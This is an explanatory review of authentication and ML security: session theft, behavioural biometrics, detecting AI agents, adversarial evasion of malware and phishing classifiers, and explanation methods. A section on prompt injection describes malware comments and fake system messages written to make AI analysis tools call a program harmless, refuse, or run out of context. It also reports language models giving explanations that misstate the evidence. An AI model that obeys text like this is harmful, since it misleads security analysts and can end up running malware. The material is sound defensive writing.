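An attacker can also avoid the login. After a user logs in, the service gives the browser a session token, usually stored in a cookie, so the user does not have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the token can take over the open session without a password or a second factor. Lin and colleagues note that risk checks typically run only at login, and cite a website that stopped this kind of theft by repeating the checks on later requests.

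Continuous authentication applies that idea to the whole session. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) describes it as reassessing the user's identity after login, and proposes restricting the user's permissions while doubt remains. A bank could, for example, let the user see the balance but not send money. *SoK* (2025), a review of adaptive authentication on mobile devices, found continuous authentication in 62% of the papers it covered.

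### Typing rhythm and movement

Continuous checks work best with signals that users produce anyway, such as behavioural biometrics. Software can record how long a typist holds each key and how long they wait before pressing the next. It can also record the path and speed of a mouse, the shape of a swipe, or a person's gait, which the phone's motion sensors measure. A matcher then compares the recording with the user's template, as it would with a face.

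People's behaviour varies much more than their faces do. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026), Parkinson, Khan and colleagues studied 85 people who typed 40 passwords four times each in weekly sessions for eight weeks. Across four matchers, including two neural networks, the equal error rate (EER) ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% when the template was from the same week, and from 25.5% to 37.1% when it was seven weeks old.

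Even at 14.6%, each kind of error would occur about one time in seven. The impostors were other participants typing normally, not deliberate imitators. The neural networks were not tuned and might do better with more work. A person's typing can change with practice or different equipment, and regular re-enrolment reduces the effect.

Typing rhythm can still contribute to a risk score. At an EER of 14.6%, a match is about six times as probable for the owner as for an impostor (85.4 ÷ 14.6). If typing is independent of the other signals, a match therefore divides the risk score by about six. The score for the earlier hotel login would fall from 12.5 to about 2, and the user would not need more proof. With a seven-week-old template, the EER is 25.5% and a match divides the score by only about three.

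Some services use behaviour for the simpler task of telling people from programs. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, found that publicly released detectors accepted synthetic typing and mouse movement as human, and that detectors trained on older imitations did no better than chance. Detectors trained on the new imitations regained some accuracy, and the software's timing between actions still differed from people's. The study did not test whether software can imitate a particular person's rhythm, which an impostor would need to do to fool a behavioural matcher.

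### When the owner sends an AI agent

Many services treat automation as a sign of attack, but this is becoming less reliable because people now let AI agents use their accounts. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month in December 2026. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both Dots and Meta's rival product, Muse, can access users' emails and logins.

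Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). If it logs in to a shop through that browser, the shop sees an unfamiliar device on an unfamiliar network, much like the third login in the earlier example, which the service refused. The owner's typing rhythm is also missing. The shop turns away paying customers if it blocks such logins, but ignoring the warning signs would make it easier for attackers' bots to log in.

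One response is to treat agents as a separate category. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a browser. Three detectors that had only the labels "human" and "bot" classified 30% to 39% of these sessions as human. Adding "agent" as a third label let the detectors identify every agent session.

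The test covered one AI model and one way of controlling the browser. The detectors recognised traces of the automation software, such as missing mouse signals, so they could fail to detect an agent that leaves no such traces. They also cannot determine whether the account's owner sent the agent.

Agents can instead identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, as in Cloudflare's Signed Agents, which Choudhary and colleagues describe. This is more reliable than guessing from mouse movements, but a criminal could give a legitimate agent a stolen password. The service therefore also needs evidence that the account's owner approved the action, such as a confirmation on the owner's phone. Dots ask their user for approval before sensitive actions, but this protects the account's owner only if the user is the owner.

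### A language model as the judge

In November 2026, Halim, Chekole and Zhou proposed letting a language model weigh behavioural evidence. They tested their system, *LABBA*, on an unusual biometric, the sound of a person blowing on a phone for five seconds. A neural network turns the sound into an embedding and compares it with the user's template. Other software compares the number, length, spacing, shape and strength of the blows.

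The system converts the results into words, from "very good" to "bad", or into scores from 0 to 100. It puts these into a written prompt for Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, which answers "accept" or "reject" and gives a reason. The researchers tested the system on 500 recordings from 50 people:

| Version | False match rate (FMR) | False non-match rate (FNMR) | Time taken by the language model |
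|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and fixed threshold | 0.13% | 43.64% | None |
| Language model, given words | 0.21% | 18.27% | 8.2 seconds |
| Language model, given scores | 0.38% | 13.80% | 11.6 seconds |

The language model versions refused far fewer genuine users, but the version with scores accepted almost three times as many impostors as the fixed-threshold version. The language model may not be the reason for the lower refusal rate, because its prompt included the measurements of the blows, while the fixed-threshold version used only the embedding. Lowering the threshold would also have reduced that version's 43.64% refusal rate. A fairer test would give the same measurements to an ordinary classifier and compare the systems at the same false match rate.

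The headline accuracy of 99.46% is also less impressive than it looks. The reported error rates imply that only about 1.8% of the comparisons were between recordings of the same person, so a system that refused everybody would have been about 98.2% accurate.

A language model also brings new risks. Its answers can vary between runs or misstate the evidence, and the researchers left the study of its consistency to future work. They argue that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input, would be difficult because the model receives only labels or scores. They make similar arguments about attacks that use imitated or synthetic blowing, but they tested none of these attacks.

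The written reason is also not a dependable record of the evidence. In one published example, the model rejected an attempt because of a bad embedding match. Its explanation listed the strength and total effort of the blows as "good", although both were only "okay" in the prompt, and left out that the spacing was also "bad". The decision was right, but an analyst who read only the explanation would be misinformed about the evidence.

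## How do attackers evade AI tools that screen files, traffic and alerts?

Attackers mostly evade these tools with simple tricks, such as blurring the logo on a phishing page or adding harmless material to a malicious file. There is little evidence that they use the calculated changes that researchers study. Attackers can also target security assistants built on language models by putting text in a malicious file that can act as an instruction to the model. In recent tests, the most effective of these texts helped the attacker in about 35% of runs.

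### What the tools learn

A malware classifier learns to separate malicious files from harmless ones, usually without running them. Software first turns each file into a list of measurements, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 3.2 million files, in which 2,568 numbers represent each Windows program. The numbers record properties such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, whether certain text appears and some details of the file's digital signature. The classifier combines these numbers into a score, and its owner decides how high a score triggers an alarm.

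Intrusion detectors examine features of network traffic, such as the size and timing of messages. Phishing filters examine a web page's address, code or appearance. Many attacks involve no malicious file. In *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that puts the share of attempted breaches using malware below 20%. Some of these researchers work for CrowdStrike.

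A malware author can change anything about a file as long as it still works, and the file only has to avoid looking malicious. This gives the author more freedom than an impostor at a face check, who must produce something close to one person's template.

### Changing a program without breaking it

That last condition makes the attack harder to calculate. If an attacker changes the pixels of a photo, the result is still a photo. But a calculated change to a program's features may describe a program that nobody can build, or one that no longer steals anything. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. If φ is the step that turns a program z into features, the attacker needs a new program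 z′ for which:

classifier(φ(z′)) = harmless, and z′ still does what z did

An attacker cannot simply invert φ, the mapping from programs to features, to get a program with the desired features. Code that adds one useful feature also usually adds others, some of which may look suspicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on such an attack. The attacker can make only certain changes, for example adding code but not removing it. The altered program must keep its malicious function and look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any cleaning the defender does first, such as removing code that never runs.

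They then built an attack that met these constraints for Android apps. Their software copied pieces of real, harmless apps into malicious ones, in places where the phone would never run them. They attacked Drebin, a well-known research classifier that they had trained and tested on about 170,000 apps. Every altered app that the software managed to build evaded Drebin, and building each one took a few minutes on average. A hardened version of Drebin forced the software to add more features but did not stop the attack.

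The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the copying software crashed, and the attacker knew everything about the classifier. Drebin never runs the apps it checks, so a tool that monitors apps as they run might have caught the malicious ones.

### The Cylance bypass

The commercial antivirus product CylancePROTECT failed in a similar way in 2019, when Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, added text from a video game to the end of malicious files. According to SC Media's trade-press report *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered files, including all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019. In Cylance's own tests, the attack had a 50% success rate.

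The CERT Coordination Center's public warning *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) attributes the bypass to the model's over-reliance on particular pieces of text. An unskilled attacker could exploit this flaw without rewriting the malware.

Cylance issued a patch within three days of learning of the problem. It added a check for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's text but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed similar attacks. It advised makers to keep using older methods, such as fixed rules and lists of known malware, alongside machine learning.

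### Malware that every scanner missed

EMBER2024 gives a more recent measure. Joyce and colleagues collected files from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They set aside 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first but at least five flagged a month or more later. They tested a simple classifier, made of many small decision trees, on three groups of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files.

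| Malware in the test | Malicious files | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| From families absent in training | 2,709 | Not given | 0.899 |
| Missed by every scanner at first | 6,315 | 0.954 | 0.572 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. The classifier ranked 0.3% of such pairs in the wrong order with ordinary malware and 4.6% with the evasive files, about 15 times as many.

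PR AUC summarises how many alarms are real across all possible thresholds. It depends on how rare malware is in the test, so the fall from 0.997 to 0.572 partly reflects the smaller number of malicious files. The new families were even rarer, yet the score on them was 0.899, so rarity cannot explain the whole fall and the evasive files were also harder to detect.

The test probably understates the problem. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it on the later scan, so malware that still evaded every product at that point would count as harmless. They also discarded files they could not clearly label, which removed hard cases. But the evasive files may have escaped detection simply because they were new, and the data contain no evidence that their makers were trying to fool machine learning.

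### Cheap tricks instead of gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing filter. The filter used several image models, and in July 2022 it sent analysts 9,174 web pages that it could not classify confidently. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The other 4,500 or so were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

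The 100 evasive pages used simple methods, and some combined several:

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped image | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Attackers can do all of this without computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how the attackers made the pages. Their sample also contains only pages that received an uncertain score from the filter. It omits pages that fooled the filter completely, because those would have been confidently scored as harmless and never reached an analyst.

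The argument that calculated attacks are impractical is stronger for intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see the model or submit trial inputs to it, and that traffic features are closely linked. For example, sending data more slowly also makes the connection last longer. The paper considers it more practical for attackers to make simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

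Publicised attacks can also give a misleading picture of the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world cases and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can use trial and error, without gradients, to find ways to evade detection.

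The number of queries an attacker makes is a poor measure of effort, as an evasion contest in 2021 showed. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winning team of two people used only 320 queries but took 42 days. The third-place team, a single person, used 608 queries and took 12 days. The fourth team used an automated search that made 9,982 queries. A limit on queries would stop that kind of search more easily than it would stop a patient expert.

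Cost may explain why criminals prefer simple methods. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common trace costs more than calculating an adversarial example. This could change, as Raff and colleagues note that AI can help attackers probe defences more systematically and refine attacks at scale. Most of the evidence about real attackers predates today's AI agents.

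Defenders should deal with the easy tricks first and should not let any single model decide alone. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's anti-spam system, which checks in turn whether a program is acting instead of a person, whether the account is genuine, whether its activity looks normal, and whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check was responsible. If the checks were independent, an attack with a 30% chance of passing each one would pass all four less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). Real checks overlap, though, and a spammer with a stolen account in good standing may get past two or three of them at once.

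### Why most alarms are false

As with cloned voices on bank calls, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare, even if nobody tries to evade the detector. Suppose that a company's tools examine a million events, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events:

true alerts = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or fewer than one in 100. The false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching every attack would add one true alert, while a lower false alarm rate changes the picture completely:

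| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The simple EMBER2024 classifier caught 94.48% of ordinary malware at a false alarm rate of 1%, in a test where half the files were malicious. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, as in the example above, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

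False alarms also help attackers. Raff and colleagues write that an analyst may face hundreds or thousands of alerts. At five minutes each, 10,098 alerts would take about 840 hours to check, so an attack can trigger an alert and still succeed if no analyst checks the alert in time.

### Tests that flatter the detector

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list ten common mistakes, including ignoring how rare attacks are. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the mistakes in every one. The most common mistake, at least partly present in 90% of the papers, was using test data that did not represent the real problem.

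When the Android malware detector Drebin was trained on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, it detected 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it detected only 84.6%. In the first test, Drebin had partly learned to recognise the store, as one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was a link to Google Play.

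Accuracy hardly showed the problem, falling only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one.

Another mistake is to mix old and new files at random before splitting them into training and test data. The classifier then learns from malware that appeared after some of its test files, which no real product can do. Arp and colleagues found that 73% of the papers had, at least in part, this flaw or another that gave the classifier information it would not have in real use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends their list to anyone planning an experiment.

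A fair test has to account for how software and attacks change over time. New versions of programming tools produce different files from the same code, and attackers alter whatever defenders have learned to detect. Raff and colleagues write that these changes quickly make ordinary classifiers less effective.

EMBER2024 supports this only in part. The classifier still scored 0.997 on test files that appeared one to 12 weeks after the training files, but most of the malware in that period belonged to families in its training data. Its lower score for new families suggests that a detector's accuracy depends less on its age than on how much unfamiliar malware has appeared since its training. Twelve weeks is too short to show what happens over a year.

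Retraining helps but takes time, because somebody must first determine which new files are malicious. An experienced analyst may need hours or weeks to examine one program in detail. A retrained model can also misclassify files that the old version classified correctly.

### Text that gives orders to the assistant

Security teams increasingly use language models to summarise suspicious files, answer questions about them and sort alerts. The model receives the analyst's request and the contents of the file as one stream of text. *GuardBreaker* (2026), an article by the security company ESET, explains that today's models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. An attacker can therefore try prompt injection by writing an instruction into the file. The same technique can work through anything else the model reads, such as a phishing email or a log, which may record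 text that the attacker typed into a login form.

In 2025, attackers began putting text in malware to persuade AI analysis tools that the program was harmless. Check Point Research's *AI Evasion* describes the first case the company knew of, which failed. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines 84 samples from four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026 for the security group Cisco Talos. One early script contained a comment telling AI tools that the script only generated prime numbers. At least four other attackers copied the comment word for word.

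Later attempts were more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware, which it links to North Korea, that contained 38 fake system messages about failures such as expired sessions and full disks. The messages imitated the format of an analysis tool, apparently to make the model abandon its analysis. ESET found a script, used by a Russia-aligned group against a target in Ukraine, with a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. The comment was meant to make the model refuse and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. In another case, a software package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text the model could take in.

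These cases show what the attackers intended, but not that they fooled any victim's tool. The best evidence on effectiveness comes from Fetterman's tests, in which the best techniques worked in about 35% of runs. An attacker can't rely on that rate, but adding a comment takes almost no effort and does not affect how the malware runs.

The text also makes the attack easier to detect, because it must be left readable for the model to process it. Fetterman's group searches for such text as a sign of malware. A tool could likewise treat a refusal or an unfinished analysis as suspicious, in which case the nuclear weapon comment would help it detect the malware.

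Cylance could remove the features that Skylight had exploited, but an AI assistant needs to read to do its job, so its makers cannot remove the ability that attackers exploit. Fetterman and SentinelLABS advise them to build tools that treat everything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. SentinelLABS adds that developers may have to keep some hostile content away from the model.

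An AI assistant that only writes reports can mislead an analyst, but an agent with permission to run programs could infect the computer it is supposed to protect. Sandle (2026), in *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn*, describes Friendly Fire, research on AI agents that work on security tasks with little supervision.

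## Why is it hard to say why a model accepted or refused someone?

A service can always report that a score was below its threshold, but it usually can't establish what in a face picture lowered the score. Risk scores are easier to explain because their inputs have names, such as device and location. For other models, researchers have developed separate methods that compute an explanation after the decision, called a post-hoc explanation. These methods often disagree, and in one test on a liveness check, two common ones did worse than choosing regions at random.

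### Four things people call an explanation

In the earlier example, a login scored 0.58 against a threshold of 0.60. A support agent could explain the refusal in four ways: the score was too low, a shadow over the eyes lowered it, the customer would have passed if they had been near a window, or the model handles shadows badly because its training data had few dark pictures. All four could be true, but the service can usually confirm only the first.

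| Explanation | Face match | Liveness check | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score and the threshold | Available | Available | Available |
| The features that moved the score | Regions of the picture | Regions of the picture | Named features with weights |
| A change that would have reversed the result | Found by trial, such as better light | Found by trial, such as better light | Often easy to calculate, such as a known device |
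| Why the model learned its rule | Needs a study of the training data | Needs a study of the training data | Clear if the score comes from counted logins |

Even the score can mislead if it is poorly calibrated.

A statement such as "you would have passed near a window" is a counterfactual explanation, which *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) defines as the smallest change to the input that would alter the model's output. For a face picture, this change is often useless as an explanation because it is usually an adversarial example, a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. A helpful counterfactual must involve only things the customer can change, such as the light or their glasses, and the service would have to test pictures with those changes.

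To learn why a model uses a rule, someone has to examine its training data. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) did this for a detector of malicious PDF files in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. The detector relied heavily on the number of JavaScript elements, which made sense because JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious files and only about 6% of the harmless ones. But it also used the number of boxes the size of US letter paper, which has little to do with security. An explanation of one decision could show that the detector used this number, but not that it did so because of an accident of the training data.

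### Why a face match has no named parts

Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions from each position in the embeddings. In the earlier example, the template (1, 2, 2) and the sample (2, 2, 1) scored 8/9, and the three positions contributed 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9. These contributions have no fixed meaning, because rotating every embedding in the same way changes them without changing any similarity. For example, two identical embeddings (1, 0) have a similarity of 1, all of it from the first position. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both become (0.71, 0.71) and each position contributes half, so the apparent reason for the score changes even though the decision doesn't.

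Some directions in embedding space correspond to things people can name. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) rewrote each 512-number embedding as a combination of about 32 directions from a dictionary of 8,192. They found directions that matched descriptions such as "bald", "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They then pushed embeddings strongly along each direction in turn and checked whether the matcher still recognised the person.

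The four face models still accepted nearly all genuine pairs after a change to any one direction. At a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, they wrongly refused 0.20% to 0.33% of genuine pairs before the change. Changing the most disruptive direction raised this false non-match rate (FNMR) to at most 0.73%. Identity therefore seems to depend on many directions together, so a single feature such as glasses would rarely explain a refusal. The list of directions is also incomplete, since the rewritten embeddings had an average similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 to the originals.

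Liveness checks answer "live" or "fake", but the evidence may be a texture or printing pattern that people can't see, so a heat map can mark the forehead without showing what was wrong with it. The marked region may also be off the face. *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (Shadman, Murshed and Hussain, 2025) shows a genuine picture that the model classified correctly, in which two of the three most important regions were off the face. A heat map does not show whether the model used a real clue in the background, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, or had learned irrelevant details of the places where its training pictures were taken.

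A language model can explain a face matcher's decision in words, but the reasons it gives may be wrong. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) reports that when the face matcher AdaFace wrongly matched two people, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cited their eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. When AdaFace wrongly rejected two images of the same person, GPT-4o cited misaligned eyes, noses and jawlines. Given a different prompt, it answered correctly for both pairs and again confidently cited facial features. Such explanations can sound convincing whatever the matcher decided. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* calls for researchers to tie these explanations closely to the visual evidence.

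### Grad-CAM and LIME

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a heat map for convolutional networks, which process a picture in layers. The last convolutional layer contains many small grids, called feature maps, and each grid responds to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM works in four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each cell of each grid would affect the model's output.
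2. Average the gradients over each grid. The average is that grid's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and replace negative values with zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture and colour it.

If Aₖ is grid k and wₖ is its weight, the third step is:

heat map = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ)

For a face match, the output in the first step is the similarity score. The method is fast because it needs only one backward pass through part of the network, but the map is coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues describe grids of 14 by 14 cells. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) examined face networks with grids of 7 by 7, so 49 cells cover the whole picture. The smooth colours come from enlarging the map.

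Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this by finding which pixels influenced each cell. The assumption roughly held in a shallow face network. In deeper networks, cells at the top of the grid depended heavily on pixels in the middle of the face, so a heat map could mark the forehead when the nose was responsible.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the picture into patches, greys out random sets of them and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then looks for a simple weighted sum g that predicts those outputs:

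minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The patches with the largest weights in g are the explanation. For a risk score, LIME alters features such as the device or hour instead of patches.

LIME's weighted sum may fit poorly if the model's behaviour is complicated even for similar inputs. Patches also cannot represent a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". Greying out one patch leaves the rest sepia, so no single patch explains the label. A liveness check that reacts to a faint colour cast from a screen would pose the same problem. LIME's explanations also depend on how it samples the altered copies, which is one reason *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gives for treating them as uncertain.

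### SHAP and a worked risk score

SHAP also tests altered copies, but it weights them so that the results approximate Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payout fairly among the players. In SHAP the players are the features and the payout is the model's score. The share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in the set, n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the others have typical values. In effect, the formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much adding feature i raises the score.

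Suppose that a login comes from a new device in a new country at 3 a.m. The typical values are the user's own phone, home country and daytime. A made-up model gives these scores, and the service refuses logins that score above 50:

| Unusual features | Risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Device | 28 |
| Country | 40 |
| Hour | 16 |
| Device and country | 82 |
| Device and hour | 34 |
| Country and hour | 46 |
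| All three | 94 |

With three features, the weights are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one feature and 1/3 when it contains two. The share of the device is therefore:

(28 − 10)/3 + (82 − 40)/6 + (34 − 16)/6 + (94 − 46)/3 = 6 + 7 + 3 + 16 = 32

The same calculation gives 44 for the country and 8 for the hour. The shares and the starting score of 10 add up to the whole score of 94.

The shares do not show what would have changed the result. The table gives a score of 46 for the same login from the user's own phone, so the service would have accepted it. Subtracting the device's 32 points from 94 gives 62, which would have meant a refusal. The subtraction gives the wrong score because the device and the country raise the score far more together than separately, and the Shapley value splits that extra amount between them. A customer who wants to get in needs to know what would have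 changed the result, while an analyst may also want the shares.

Each feature's share also depends on the typical values used for comparison. If the comparison were with a typical attack instead of the user's normal login, both the total and each feature's share of it would change.

### What an explanation costs in time

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of features, or 2ⁿ scores for n features. That is eight scores for three features and 1,048,576 for twenty. At one millisecond per score, twenty features would take about 17 minutes and thirty would take more than 12 days.

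One shortcut is to test a random sample of combinations. Testing two thousand would take two seconds, but the results are estimates that change from run to run. Halving the typical sampling error takes about four times as many combinations.

A faster method exists for risk scores built from decision trees. A tree applies a short series of tests, so many combinations of features lead to the same endpoint, and an algorithm can process them together. For 500 trees with 64 endpoints each and up to six tests per path, this takes roughly a million simple steps, which a processor finishes in milliseconds. The results are exact, but only for one particular way of filling in the missing features, which in the usual version is based on how often the training data followed each branch. The method also works only for trees, so it can't explain a face matcher.

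How quickly a system must produce an explanation depends on who is waiting for it. A customer who has just spent 20 seconds on an active liveness check would notice another ten seconds for an explanation. In Zhang and Günther's tests, heat maps for a pair of faces took from half a second to almost 14 seconds to produce. LIME could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a 2016 laptop, but took about ten minutes for a prediction from an image network.

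The service can also decide first and explain only the refusals later. At three seconds each, explaining the 50,000 daily refusals from the earlier example would take about 42 hours of computing, which two machines could finish within the day. An analyst reviewing a case later could then see an explanation that takes too long to generate during login.

### How researchers test faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's output. Nobody has a correct explanation to compare it with, so tests of faithfulness are indirect.

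In a deletion test, researchers remove the regions or features that the explanation marks as important, and the model's score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty picture and adds the marked regions first, so the score should rise quickly. Both tests produce unnatural pictures. Zhang and Günther point out that covering a region with a black square adds sharp edges that the model may react to, while blurring it may leave enough information for a modern network to use.

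Another test replaces the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. The randomised model has learned nothing, so its heat map should look very different. Zhang and Günther cite a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some kinds of heat map were insensitive to the parameters. Such a map may look sensible because it traces the outlines in the picture, but it provides no evidence about the model.

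Researchers can also compare the explanations from several methods, or from several runs of one method. Large differences mean that the reason an analyst sees depends on the choice of method or on chance. Agreement does not prove that the explanations are right, since two methods can share a flaw.

In an early comparison of this kind in security, Warnecke and colleagues applied six methods to four neural networks that detected Android malware, malicious PDF files and flaws in program code. The methods often ranked different features as the most important. Results from LIME, SHAP and a similar method, LEMNA, also varied between runs. For one Android detector, repeated runs of SHAP on the same app shared only about a quarter of their top ten features. The other three methods, which used the network's internal calculations, produced the same results every time and usually did better in deletion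 tests.

LIME and SHAP, which change an app's features at random, sometimes produced no usable explanation. To explain why a model classified an app as harmless, they need altered copies that the model classifies as malicious, but removing features from a harmless app rarely produces one. In one collection, only 31% of the harmless apps yielded enough such copies to meet even a low minimum.

These results are a poor guide to today's risk scores because the networks had only four to six layers, some of the inputs had thousands of features, and LIME used 500 altered copies. SHAP would be much more stable with a few dozen features, and the tree method doesn't use random sampling.

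### Results for faces and liveness checks

FAME, Zhang and Günther's own method, uses an adversarial attack as an explanation. It changes a face picture in small steps to lower its similarity to another picture of the same person, then marks the pixels that changed most. The researchers compared it with four other methods on three collections of faces. These are the results for matching frontal pictures with profiles, using the largest network:

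| Method | Average accuracy as marked pixels disappear (lower is better) | Average accuracy as marked pixels appear (higher is better) | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 85.2% | 0.5 s |
| Grad-CAM without averaging | 59.3% | 94.4% | 0.7 s |
| CorrRISE | 56.3% | 96.1% | 10.6 s |
| FGGB | 58.7% | 90.9% | 13.7 s |
| FAME | 55.8% | 96.2% | 3.0 s |

Ordinary Grad-CAM did worst in both tests, probably because its averaging step suits networks that average their feature maps, and these face networks don't. FAME did only very slightly better than CorrRISE but is more than three times as fast.

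The comparison covers the regions that make two faces look alike. A refused user would want to know which regions made the faces look different, but that is harder to determine. Zhang and Günther also mapped these regions but did not score the maps, because they doubt that "dissimilar regions" always make sense. When two pictures show different people, almost everything may differ.

For liveness checks, Shadman and colleagues developed Ensemble-CAM, which averages the heat maps from Grad-CAM and two of its variants, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM, and keeps the top 10% of the area. They tested it by blacking out everything else in 4,000 pictures and measuring how often the model changed its answer. If the kept regions are the ones the model relies on, few answers should change.

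| Regions kept | Answers that changed | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-CAM | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| Random | 26.9% | 26.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 27.1% | 21.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 35.3% | 28.8% |
| HiResCAM | 50.6% | 37.1% |

Ensemble-CAM did better than random regions, but Grad-CAM and HiResCAM did worse on both measures. Their maps were not necessarily wrong, because the test may have measured the model's reaction to mostly black pictures as well as the quality of the maps. With HiResCAM, the model changed about half of its answers. This would happen if it gave the same answer to every mostly black picture, because half of the pictures were genuine and half were fakes. The model also passed 12.4% of the fakes as genuine (its APCER), so it was far weaker than the best commercial products.

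An explanation method may also work better for some people than for others. In *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained one liveness model on pictures of both men and women, one on men only and one on women only. They inserted or deleted 5% to 30% of each picture's pixels, in order of importance according to Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, and measured the average of APCER and BPCER. They compared the areas under the resulting error curves after adjusting for the model's original difference between men and women.

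The gaps were 0.005 to 0.007 for the model trained on both and 0.007 to 0.015 for the others, on areas of roughly 0.05 to 0.13. Huber and colleagues conclude that the tools show clear signs of gender bias, but they report no test of whether gaps this small could be due to chance. The gaps were smallest for the model trained on both, so they may come from the liveness models instead of the explanation tools. If the gaps are real, the reasons a service gives for a refusal would be less reliable for one group.

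### Should the model be interpretable from the start?

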